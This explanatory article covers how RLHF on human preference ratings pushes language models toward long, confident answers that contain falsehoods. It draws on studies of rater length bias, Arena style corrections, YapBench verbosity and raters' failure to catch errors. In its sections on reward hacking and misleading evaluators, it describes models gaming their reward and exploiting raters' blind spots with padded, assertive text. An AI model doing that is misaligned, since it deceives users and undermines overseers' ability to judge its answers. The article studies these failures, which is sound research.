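# Why models trained on human ratings learn to write long answers that contain falsehoods

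## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that people rate highly. People choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Developers rely on people's choices because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer, though they sometimes prefer a longer one that contains something false.

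*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) built such cases on purpose. Wu and Aji had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answer 40 everyday questions in twelve versions that differed in length, language errors and planted factual errors. For a question about the best ways to deal with stress, one correct version recommended exercise, a healthy diet, enough sleep, meditation and the support of friends or family. A version with minor errors recommended ten hours of sleep and meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen", an invented name.

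About 377 crowdworkers then saw the answers two at a time and picked the better one or called a tie. Wu and Aji used these choices to compute Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Correct answers of about 50 words scored 970, while answers of about 100 words with one minor factual error scored 1074. Under the Elo formula, that 104-point gap means the longer, flawed answer should win about 65% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. This figure is inferred from ratings pooled over all twelve versions, not counted from direct contests between those two. Correct answers of about 100 words scored 1091, only 17 points more than those with the minor error.

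Suppose a developer now trains a chatbot on choices like these.

### Collecting preference pairs

The usual method comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn GPT-3, which only continued the text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the same stages as standard.

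Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model answers. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which produced a model that could already respond sensibly to a request. The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt, mostly from the SFT model, and a rater (a person who compares or scores model answers) ranked four to nine of them from best to worst. Each ranking yields preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

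Such a label does not record why the rater preferred the winning answer or, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, how strongly. A rater who checked every fact and one who liked the layout may produce the same label.

The labels also depend on what developers ask raters to prioritise. Ouyang and colleagues knew that their criteria could conflict, and during training they gave priority to helpfulness. In the final evaluation, they instead asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they said were what they really cared about. So the labels used to train InstructGPT were not primarily judgements of truth, even when raters made no mistakes.

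### Fitting the reward model

Training needs scores for far more answers than people can read. These scores come from a reward model, which is trained on preference pairs to give any answer a numerical score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, which predicts words, and training the rest to output a single number.

To get from "A beat B" to a number, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers y1 and y2 have scores R1 and R2, then

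P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

The further an answer's score is above its rival's, the more often raters should choose it. If the scores are equal, each answer should win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88%. The Elo formula is the same curve in different units, and 104 Elo points equal a reward difference of about 0.6. A reward model that perfectly fitted the ratings of Wu and Aji's crowdworkers would therefore score the long answer with the false detail about 0.6 higher, on average, than the short correct one.

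Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average penalty for bad predictions. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer 2 points below.

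The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scale so that the human-written examples averaged zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device", so a score of 3 does not mean that an answer is good, let alone true.

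Ouyang and colleagues' reward models could predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater could. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of raters they had not learned from with 69.6% accuracy. None of these percentages measures whether the preferred answer was correct.

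### Optimising the policy

The last stage trains the language model itself, which researchers call the policy because it assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). No human takes part in this loop. The reward model gives a single score to the whole answer, so when an answer scores well, any false sentences in it are reinforced along with the rest.

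Training does not maximise the score alone. In the form that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives as standard, the objective is to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π produces, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), which discourages the policy from moving away from π_ref, and β sets its strength. For each answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. If training has made an answer ten times as probable, the penalty is about 2.3β.

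The penalty is there because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. If the policy moves far from them, the scores become guesses, and unchecked optimisation eventually produces nonsense that scores well. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that if the score correlates with what developers want on the starting model's behaviour, a suitable penalty for departing from that behaviour guarantees a lower bound on the real improvement. It also argues that a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, would work better than KL. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it penalises a drift towards padded answers as much as an equally large drift towards accurate ones.

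The size of β matters a great deal, and a little algebra shows why. The policy that exactly maximises the objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

so training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(score difference / β). Take the difference of 0.6 from the stress example, and suppose that the starting model was equally likely to give either answer. With β = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.8 and the policy gives the long, flawed answer 65% of the time, exactly as often as the crowdworkers would have picked it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of answer length in RLHF, used a coefficient of 0.04. At that price the factor is exp(15), which is more than three million. Real training runs stop well short of this limit, and a real policy chooses among far more than two answers. Still, the arithmetic shows how a mild majority among raters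 can turn into something close to a fixed habit in the model.

RLHF can still be useful despite these problems. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, GPT-3 had been trained on neither the example answers nor the ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

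Developers usually repeat these stages. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models. New comparisons can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts raters' preferences. They help much less with errors that raters don't notice, because the next raters will probably miss them too.

### True, human and proxy reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The true reward reflects what developers want, such as a correct answer. Determining it typically requires experts without time limits, which is too expensive to do at scale. The human reward is the rating people give in practice, usually from one person with limited time. The proxy reward is the automatic score that training optimises, normally the output of a reward model.

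The proxy reward differs from the true reward because raters misjudge answers and because the reward model imperfectly predicts their judgments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines both errors into a single "proxy gap", the true reward minus the proxy. For long and partly false answers, it is useful to separate the two errors because they need different fixes. More preference pairs and a larger reward model can bring the proxy reward closer to the human reward. But the crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's experiment would still not notice John Zen, and a better reward model would only reproduce their oversight more accurately. The distinction also matters in practice because, as Wen and colleagues point out, people can recognize and reject a bad answer that exploits only the reward model, but not one that exploits a weakness the raters share.

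Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, though researchers differ on exactly what counts. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which concerns whether hacking is possible at all. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally valuable, but the proxy rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose at random, as language models do, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies just as the true reward does or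 one of the two rewards is constant. This standard is very strict, and failing it shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, not that training will find that change.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead define reward hacking by the effect of optimisation. The proxy must start out correlated with the true reward, and the trained policy must do worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. A chatbot whose answers became longer and more popular but no more or less accurate would not meet this definition. It would still count as hacking for Wen and colleagues, who look for a proxy reward that rises while the true reward does not. Their wider definition suits this subject better, because an answer that has become more convincing without becoming more correct is already a problem for anyone who relies on it.

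The mechanism does not require a scheming model, although words like "hacking" and "gaming" suggest one. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean running a search process, such as the small repeated adjustments of gradient descent, that tends to move towards policies with a higher proxy reward. If longer answers score higher, the adjustments make longer answers more common. The model does not need to represent the rater or want anything from them. Wang and colleagues argue that capable models can learn to treat the evaluator as something to manipulate, but the process described here does not depend on that.

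### Human ratings beside AI grading and automatic checks

By 2026 human ratings were one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three, the first of which is RLHF. The second, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with a known solution, and is applied mainly to mathematics and code. The third uses rubrics, which developers increasingly write for open-ended tasks. A rubric lists explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses each one, and a program combines the results into a score.

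People still take part in the process. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It does not say how much weight their choices carry relative to AI grading or automatic checks. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model also lists preference data used during reinforcement learning.

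An answer about coping with stress can't be checked against a known solution, so its reward has to come from a human or AI judge. AI judges are cheaper, but Wang and colleagues warn that the trained model then picks up the AI judge's blind spots instead of the human rater's. The two seem to share some blind spots. When Wu and Aji had GPT-4 judge the same answers as the crowdworkers, it rated 100-word answers with about three minor factual errors higher (1206) than correct 50-word answers (1096).

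## How strongly raters favour longer answers

Wu and Aji's experiment was small and used answers written for the study. In larger collections of ordinary votes, people also pick the longer answer more often than not, but usually by a modest margin. That margin varies with the task and possibly with the instructions raters receive.

### Early evidence from summarisation

Before they built InstructGPT, OpenAI researchers used essentially the same method to train models to summarise Reddit posts (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). To limit the influence of length, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or word fragments) long. The models still learned to write more than the humans had, because raters preferred longer summaries.

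To find out how much of the models' success came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted raters' choices from which system wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted choice between summaries of equal length. With this correction, the rate at which raters preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size that had learned only from examples.

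Length only weakly predicted which of two summaries a rater would choose. When both came from the same model, picking the longer one matched the rater's choice 54% to 57% of the time. A second rater agreed with the first 60% to 71% of the time.

The instructions may have contributed to the preference for length. The guidelines for these raters listed six qualities roughly in order of weight, with accuracy third and conciseness fifth. In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters had to treat each summary's length as its budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on their judgements. The material was different too, so the instructions may not fully explain the result, but raters evidently don't always favour length.

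### Chatbot Arena's correction for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. In June 2026 Arena reported an audience of more than 10 million people a month and a total of more than 82 million votes.

The site first ranked models with the Bradley–Terry formula alone, so a model could climb by being right or by being wordy. In August 2024 the research group then running it introduced a correction, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The corrected formula is

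P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The β terms are the two models' strengths, and without the last term this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The vector z holds the differences in style between the two answers, and γ holds the weight of each difference in the votes. For length, the difference is

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

which LMSYS then normalised. Dividing by the sum means that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. LMSYS treated the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in the same way. One regression on all the votes estimates every β and γ together.

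Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising here means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival should win about 56% of the time when the two models are equally strong. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists therefore arises because answers with lists tend to be longer.

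A 56% win rate sounds harmless, but models near the top of the ranking were so close together that it moved some of them a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
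| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the correction they dropped well below it.

LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. For example, explaining the steps of a reasoning problem may make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute some of the effect of quality to length. Giving each model its own strength, β, partly corrects for this by accounting for differences in the models' overall quality. It does not correct for a model writing longer answers to questions it knows more about.

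In April 2025, a public dispute arose over the tuning of models to Arena voters. Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a high Arena score earned by an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, not the version it released. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The same month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone to the style correction. The experimental Maverick and Grok-3 were among the models that fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Length was still by far the largest style effect, with a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and almost zero for emojis. Because the correction adjusted for several features at once, Maverick's fall doesn't show how much of its original score came from length.

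The coefficient also varies with the kind of comparison. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site stopped correcting for style when ranking models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added corrections for two other voter habits in a new kind of comparison, which interrupts an ongoing chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

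Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collects votes in a similar way from users of its own chat application. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than their rivals won only 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%, and some of the remaining comparisons were ties. These raw win rates also reflect any real superiority of the models that write longer answers. But when Scale AI corrected for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from first place to fourth. Poor education is an unlikely explanation, since 89% of these users had been to college. They also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may see a wait as a sign of careful thought, and they could see length the same way.

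### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared winning and losing answers in several collections of preference pairs, including 49,865 human votes from Chatbot Arena and a set from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which GPT-4 judges the answers.

| Share of answers containing | People: winners | People: losers | GPT-4: winners | GPT-4: losers |
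|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Average length (words) | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |

The answers people chose were on average 20% longer than the ones they rejected, and the answers GPT-4 chose were 36% longer than the ones it rejected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour length, bold text and lists, that GPT-4 usually favours them more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links.

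This evidence is only suggestive for people, because the answers with bold text may have come from better models. Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem when testing GPT-4 by giving it pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature, and it chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time. They didn't run this test on people. In the Arena regressions, which control for the strength of each model, people also slightly preferred bold text and lists but showed no preference for emojis.

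Other work also suggests that AI judges favour length more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used a regression to estimate what the AI judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. This raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. If people had favoured length as much as the AI judge did, correcting only the judge should have lowered the correlation. Results from AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how strongly people prefer longer answers, even when both prefer them.

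### When a longer answer is the better answer

A longer answer can cover something that a shorter one leaves out, and a voter who prefers it for that reason is judging well. So none of these figures proves that the voters were wrong.

When Stiennon and colleagues tested summaries of news articles, their raters gave the first three sentences of an article, copied word for word, 6.23 points out of 7. The official summary, about a third shorter, got 5.54. This surprised the researchers, so they looked closely at the 20 cases where the raters had most strongly favoured the copied sentences. In 13 cases the official summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had been reasonable.

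Completeness and accuracy can also conflict. In another of their examples, the writer of a Reddit post is engaged, grew up without a mother, and is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary mentions the dresses and the trouble with the bridal party, but wrongly says the writer is unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is entirely accurate, but says only that the writer expects to cry and offend the future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the fuller, inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. Neither choice seems careless, but the researchers picked this case to illustrate the dilemma, so the count isn't evidence of what raters in general prefer.

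Experts seem to care more about completeness. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, paid experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between two answers to a question and explain their choice. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each comparison. One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert chose the answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes over one that explained a single theory, and noted that both omitted genetics.

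Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had rated WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions from web pages. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers gave conciseness or specific details as the deciding reason more often than experts did. Both groups most often decided by how easy the answer was to follow. The two groups had judged different questions, and the crowdworkers' explanations were optional and much shorter, so the exact ratios mean little.

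Crowdworkers praise conciseness, while voters in general choose longer answers. These preferences are compatible because a reader can dislike padding and still be won over by specific details, such as "a professional like John Zen", which make an answer longer. Readers can easily notice details without knowing the subject, but only someone who knows what causes baldness can tell that a cause is missing.

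So when does a preference for length count as a bias? Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer a formal test. Length is spurious if

E[R | x, other features] does not depend on length

where R is the true reward and x the prompt. In other words, among answers to the same question that are alike in every other listed feature, knowing the length tells you nothing more about how good an answer is. The verdict can change with the set of answers one looks at and with the features on the list. It is also all or nothing. As Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, length is often partly informative, and the test then classes it as relevant.

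Length probably deserves some credit, and raters probably give it too much. It is therefore useful to define length bias as the amount by which extra length raises the human reward beyond what it adds to the true reward. The Arena coefficients measure only the effect on the human reward, because nobody recorded which answers were correct. They are evidence that raters prefer longer answers, but an unknown part of that preference is bias.

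Wu and Aji's ratings allow the effects of length and error to be compared in the same units. Correct answers of 100 words scored 121 Elo points higher than correct answers of 50 words, a difference about seven times as large as the drop when the longer answer contained a minor factual error. The longer answers may have deserved some of those 121 points, but a developer who puts truthfulness first could hardly accept ratings that give length so much more weight than a minor error.

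### How much chatbots over-write

On some questions extra length adds almost nothing, and there one can measure the excess directly. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 such prompts in a test called YapBench. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact, such as the largest planet in the solar system, and 118 ask for one line of code. The other 60 are too vague or empty to answer, such as "help" or "42", and call for a brief request to clarify or a simple acknowledgement. For each prompt the researchers wrote the shortest reply that was still correct, clear and sufficient. The score for an answer is

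YapScore = max(0, length of the answer − length of the shortest sufficient reply)

in characters, leaving out formatting marks and any separate reasoning. A model's overall score, its YapIndex, is the average of its median scores on the three kinds of prompt.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models and model settings available at the end of 2025. The median score was about 274 surplus characters, or some 45 words, on prompts that often need only one word. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest score, 23. GPT-5.2 scored 87, Claude Opus 4.5 97, Gemini 3 Pro 226, Claude Sonnet 4.5 285 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 540. GLM-4.5 had the highest, 1,427. The surplus also varied with the kind of prompt. GPT-5 typically added only 8.5 characters when giving a fact but 272.5 when replying to an unclear message. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so date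 accounts for about 4% of the variation.

The test measures what models write, not what raters reward, so it can't show that human ratings caused the extra length. OpenAI also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on human ratings, and it was the least wordy model tested, so this training doesn't always produce long answers. Readers may also want some of the context that the researchers counted as unnecessary.

YapBench doesn't score accuracy either, and much of the surplus text in the published examples is true. In one exception, Grok 4.1 Fast was asked for the smallest planet in the solar system. It correctly answered Mercury and gave the diameter as 4,879 km, but then added that "Pluto is larger than Mercury in diameter" and gave Pluto's diameter as 2,377 km.

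## Why raters miss false statements

A reader can catch the false claim about Pluto because the answer gives both diameters. Most false statements come with no such clue, so a rater has to look elsewhere to find out whether John Zen exists or whether a line of code works as described. That takes time, sources and often some knowledge of the subject.

### The time a check takes

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, recorded how much work thorough checking takes. They used 170 language model answers to questions about misleading claims on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan costs money. A language model split the answers into separate claims, an average of 11.3 per answer. Professional annotators then judged each claim against up to ten web pages that the researchers had already collected.

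Each annotator needed about three minutes per claim. At that rate, one person would take about 34 minutes to check an answer and more than an hour to check a preference pair. Three annotators judged every claim, at $7.50 per claim, or about $85 per answer. Even then, they could not settle 29% of the claims from the pages.

Social media rumours are probably harder to check than most of what people ask chatbots, but other careful reviews took almost as long. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) spent about 216 hours labelling errors and other flaws in 517 ChatGPT answers to programming questions, or about 25 minutes per answer. Xu and colleagues' experts spent about as long on each comparison.

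Ordinary raters work much faster. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers £0.30 to give each of two answers an overall score and £0.60 to check two answers for errors. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than a minute and a half scoring a pair and less than three minutes checking one for errors. In one experiment, workers had to use those three minutes to read the prompt, which could contain a whole news article, and check each answer for ten kinds of error. They were asked to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but at that pace they could hardly have looked up more than one or two.

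A rater who only has to pick the better answer doesn't need to check everything, because noticing one error may be enough. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), raters agreed with the known answer on 76.83% of the long factual pairs they didn't call a tie.

It is unclear whether more time alone would make raters much more accurate. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.099 between the time people took to judge claims and their accuracy. Those who judged wrongly were often still confident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants in which accuracy mostly stayed between 60% and 75% whether people answered quickly or slowly. But people tend to spend longest on the questions they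 find hardest, which could hide a benefit of taking more time. The benefit may also depend on whether they spend that time thinking or looking something up.

### What a single score leaves out

A preference label doesn't include the rater's reasons, so it doesn't show how much accuracy counted in the choice. Hosking and colleagues tried to measure how much weight raters give to different kinds of error.

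They collected 900 answers to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. Four language models had written most of the answers, and people had written the rest. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer

- was harmful,
- had mistakes in grammar or spelling,
- went beyond what a chatbot can do, for example by offering to make a phone call,
- repeated itself,
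- refused a reasonable request,
- ignored the requested format or length,
- included irrelevant material,
- stated something factually incorrect,
- misrepresented information in the request, or
- contradicted itself.

A separate group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression of the form

score ≈ a − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

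where each e records whether the first group found that kind of error, and each w is the expected drop in the score when the error is present. They used a method called Lasso, which sets the weakest weights to zero.

Six of the ten kinds of error kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had by far the largest, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. The other four kinds each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so their lack of weight is weak evidence of how much raters would mind them.

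The small weight on factual errors could reflect a deliberate choice, since a user has good reason to dislike a refusal and may forgive a wrong date, or it could mean that the people giving the scores never noticed the errors. The regression can't separate these explanations, but another of the study's measurements suggests that failure to notice errors was a large part of the problem. When several workers marked the same answers, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to see, and only 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale (Gwet's AC1) where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Unreliable marks also make a regression underestimate the weight of an error, so scorers may have cared about facts somewhat more than the weights suggest.

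After looking for errors, the workers also gave each answer an overall score. Their scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the separate group's scores were. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that people who have just looked for errors give them more weight. Some of the difference may arise simply because one person's error marks and scores should match better than those of two different people.

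In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people stated what mattered to them in an AI model's answers and then rated 29,347 answers. On average, they put the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 88.7 out of 100. Yet of the twelve text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for the other features and for which model had written it.

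In the same data, people also tended to describe longer answers as more factual and informative. The longer answers may well have been more informative, but nobody checked whether they were more factual.

### First impressions and confident wording

The halo effect is the tendency for a general impression of something to affect how people judge its particular qualities. Hosking and colleagues found signs of it in their attention checks, which paired an ordinary answer with a distractor, the same model's answer to a different prompt. Distractors were irrelevant to the request but no more likely to contain false statements, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the distractors, but not more repetition or refusals, which are easier to see.

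The researchers suspect that workers quickly decided an answer was bad and then assumed its facts were wrong. The opposite mistake matters more for training, because raters may accept false statements in an answer that makes a good impression.

To test this, they used hidden instructions to change how the models wrote. One instruction asked for answers written "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another asked for cautious, uncertain answers, as if the model didn't know the topic. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

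| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When answers were written with no style instruction, the crowdworkers found errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. The fraction was less than a tenth for assertive answers and more than half for cautious ones. The crowdworkers therefore ranked the styles in the wrong order. They found the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers found the fewest in cautious answers and considerably more in assertive ones.

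Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer factual statements that could be wrong. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' marks would have penalised the models for an improvement. (The cautious instruction did have a real cost, since it raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.)

The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers and could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

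Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher quality ratings. The correlation across all answers was 0.68, compared with 0.53 between complexity and quality. This could be because assertive answers seem better or because better answers seem more assertive. The experiment provides some evidence for the first explanation, since answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than those with no instruction, and cautious answers scored lowest. Still, cautious answers may also be less useful, so some of the difference may be deserved.

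If raters reward assertiveness, RLHF might increase it. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters thought equally good. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models also differed in other ways. Wen and colleagues later tested the effect of RLHF more directly by comparing raters' mistakes before and after the training.

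Length can make an answer more believable in much the same way. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice, on school and professional subjects, or trivia. In the experiment on length, 179 participants saw some answers with no explanation, some with a short one (typically 24 to 34 words) and some with a long one (typically 64 to 115 words). The model's answer to a given question stayed the same, so a longer explanation could not make it more accurate.

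Participants trusted answers with short explanations more than answers with none, and answers with long explanations most of all. The longer text didn't help them tell right from wrong. The researchers measured this ability with a statistic called AUC:

AUC = P(confidence in a correct answer > confidence in a wrong answer)

where one correct and one wrong answer are drawn at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants averaged 0.57 with no explanation and 0.54 with a long one, and the statistical test favoured there being no real difference.

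The models had better information than their explanations conveyed. The probabilities they assigned internally to their own answers gave an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People responded sensibly when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and they judged answers more accurately when such wording matched the model's internal probability.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be one reason models' explanations sound surer than they should, because people prefer detailed explanations. They also offer another possible cause that doesn't involve human ratings, which is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

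### How much expertise helps

Most participants in that study knew little about the multiple-choice questions. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who thought they knew a subject well were not reliably better at judging the model's answers on it, though nobody tested whether they actually knew it well.

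Kabir and colleagues studied people with relevant skills. They first found errors in 52% of 517 ChatGPT answers, and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary text in 77%. They used the free version from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. They then asked 12 programmers, most of them students, to compare some of these answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The programmers could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and compared about five pairs.

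The programmers failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. They tended to miss errors when checking meant running the code or reading long documentation. Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's thorough, logical-sounding explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing errors, but a study this small could detect only a very strong one.

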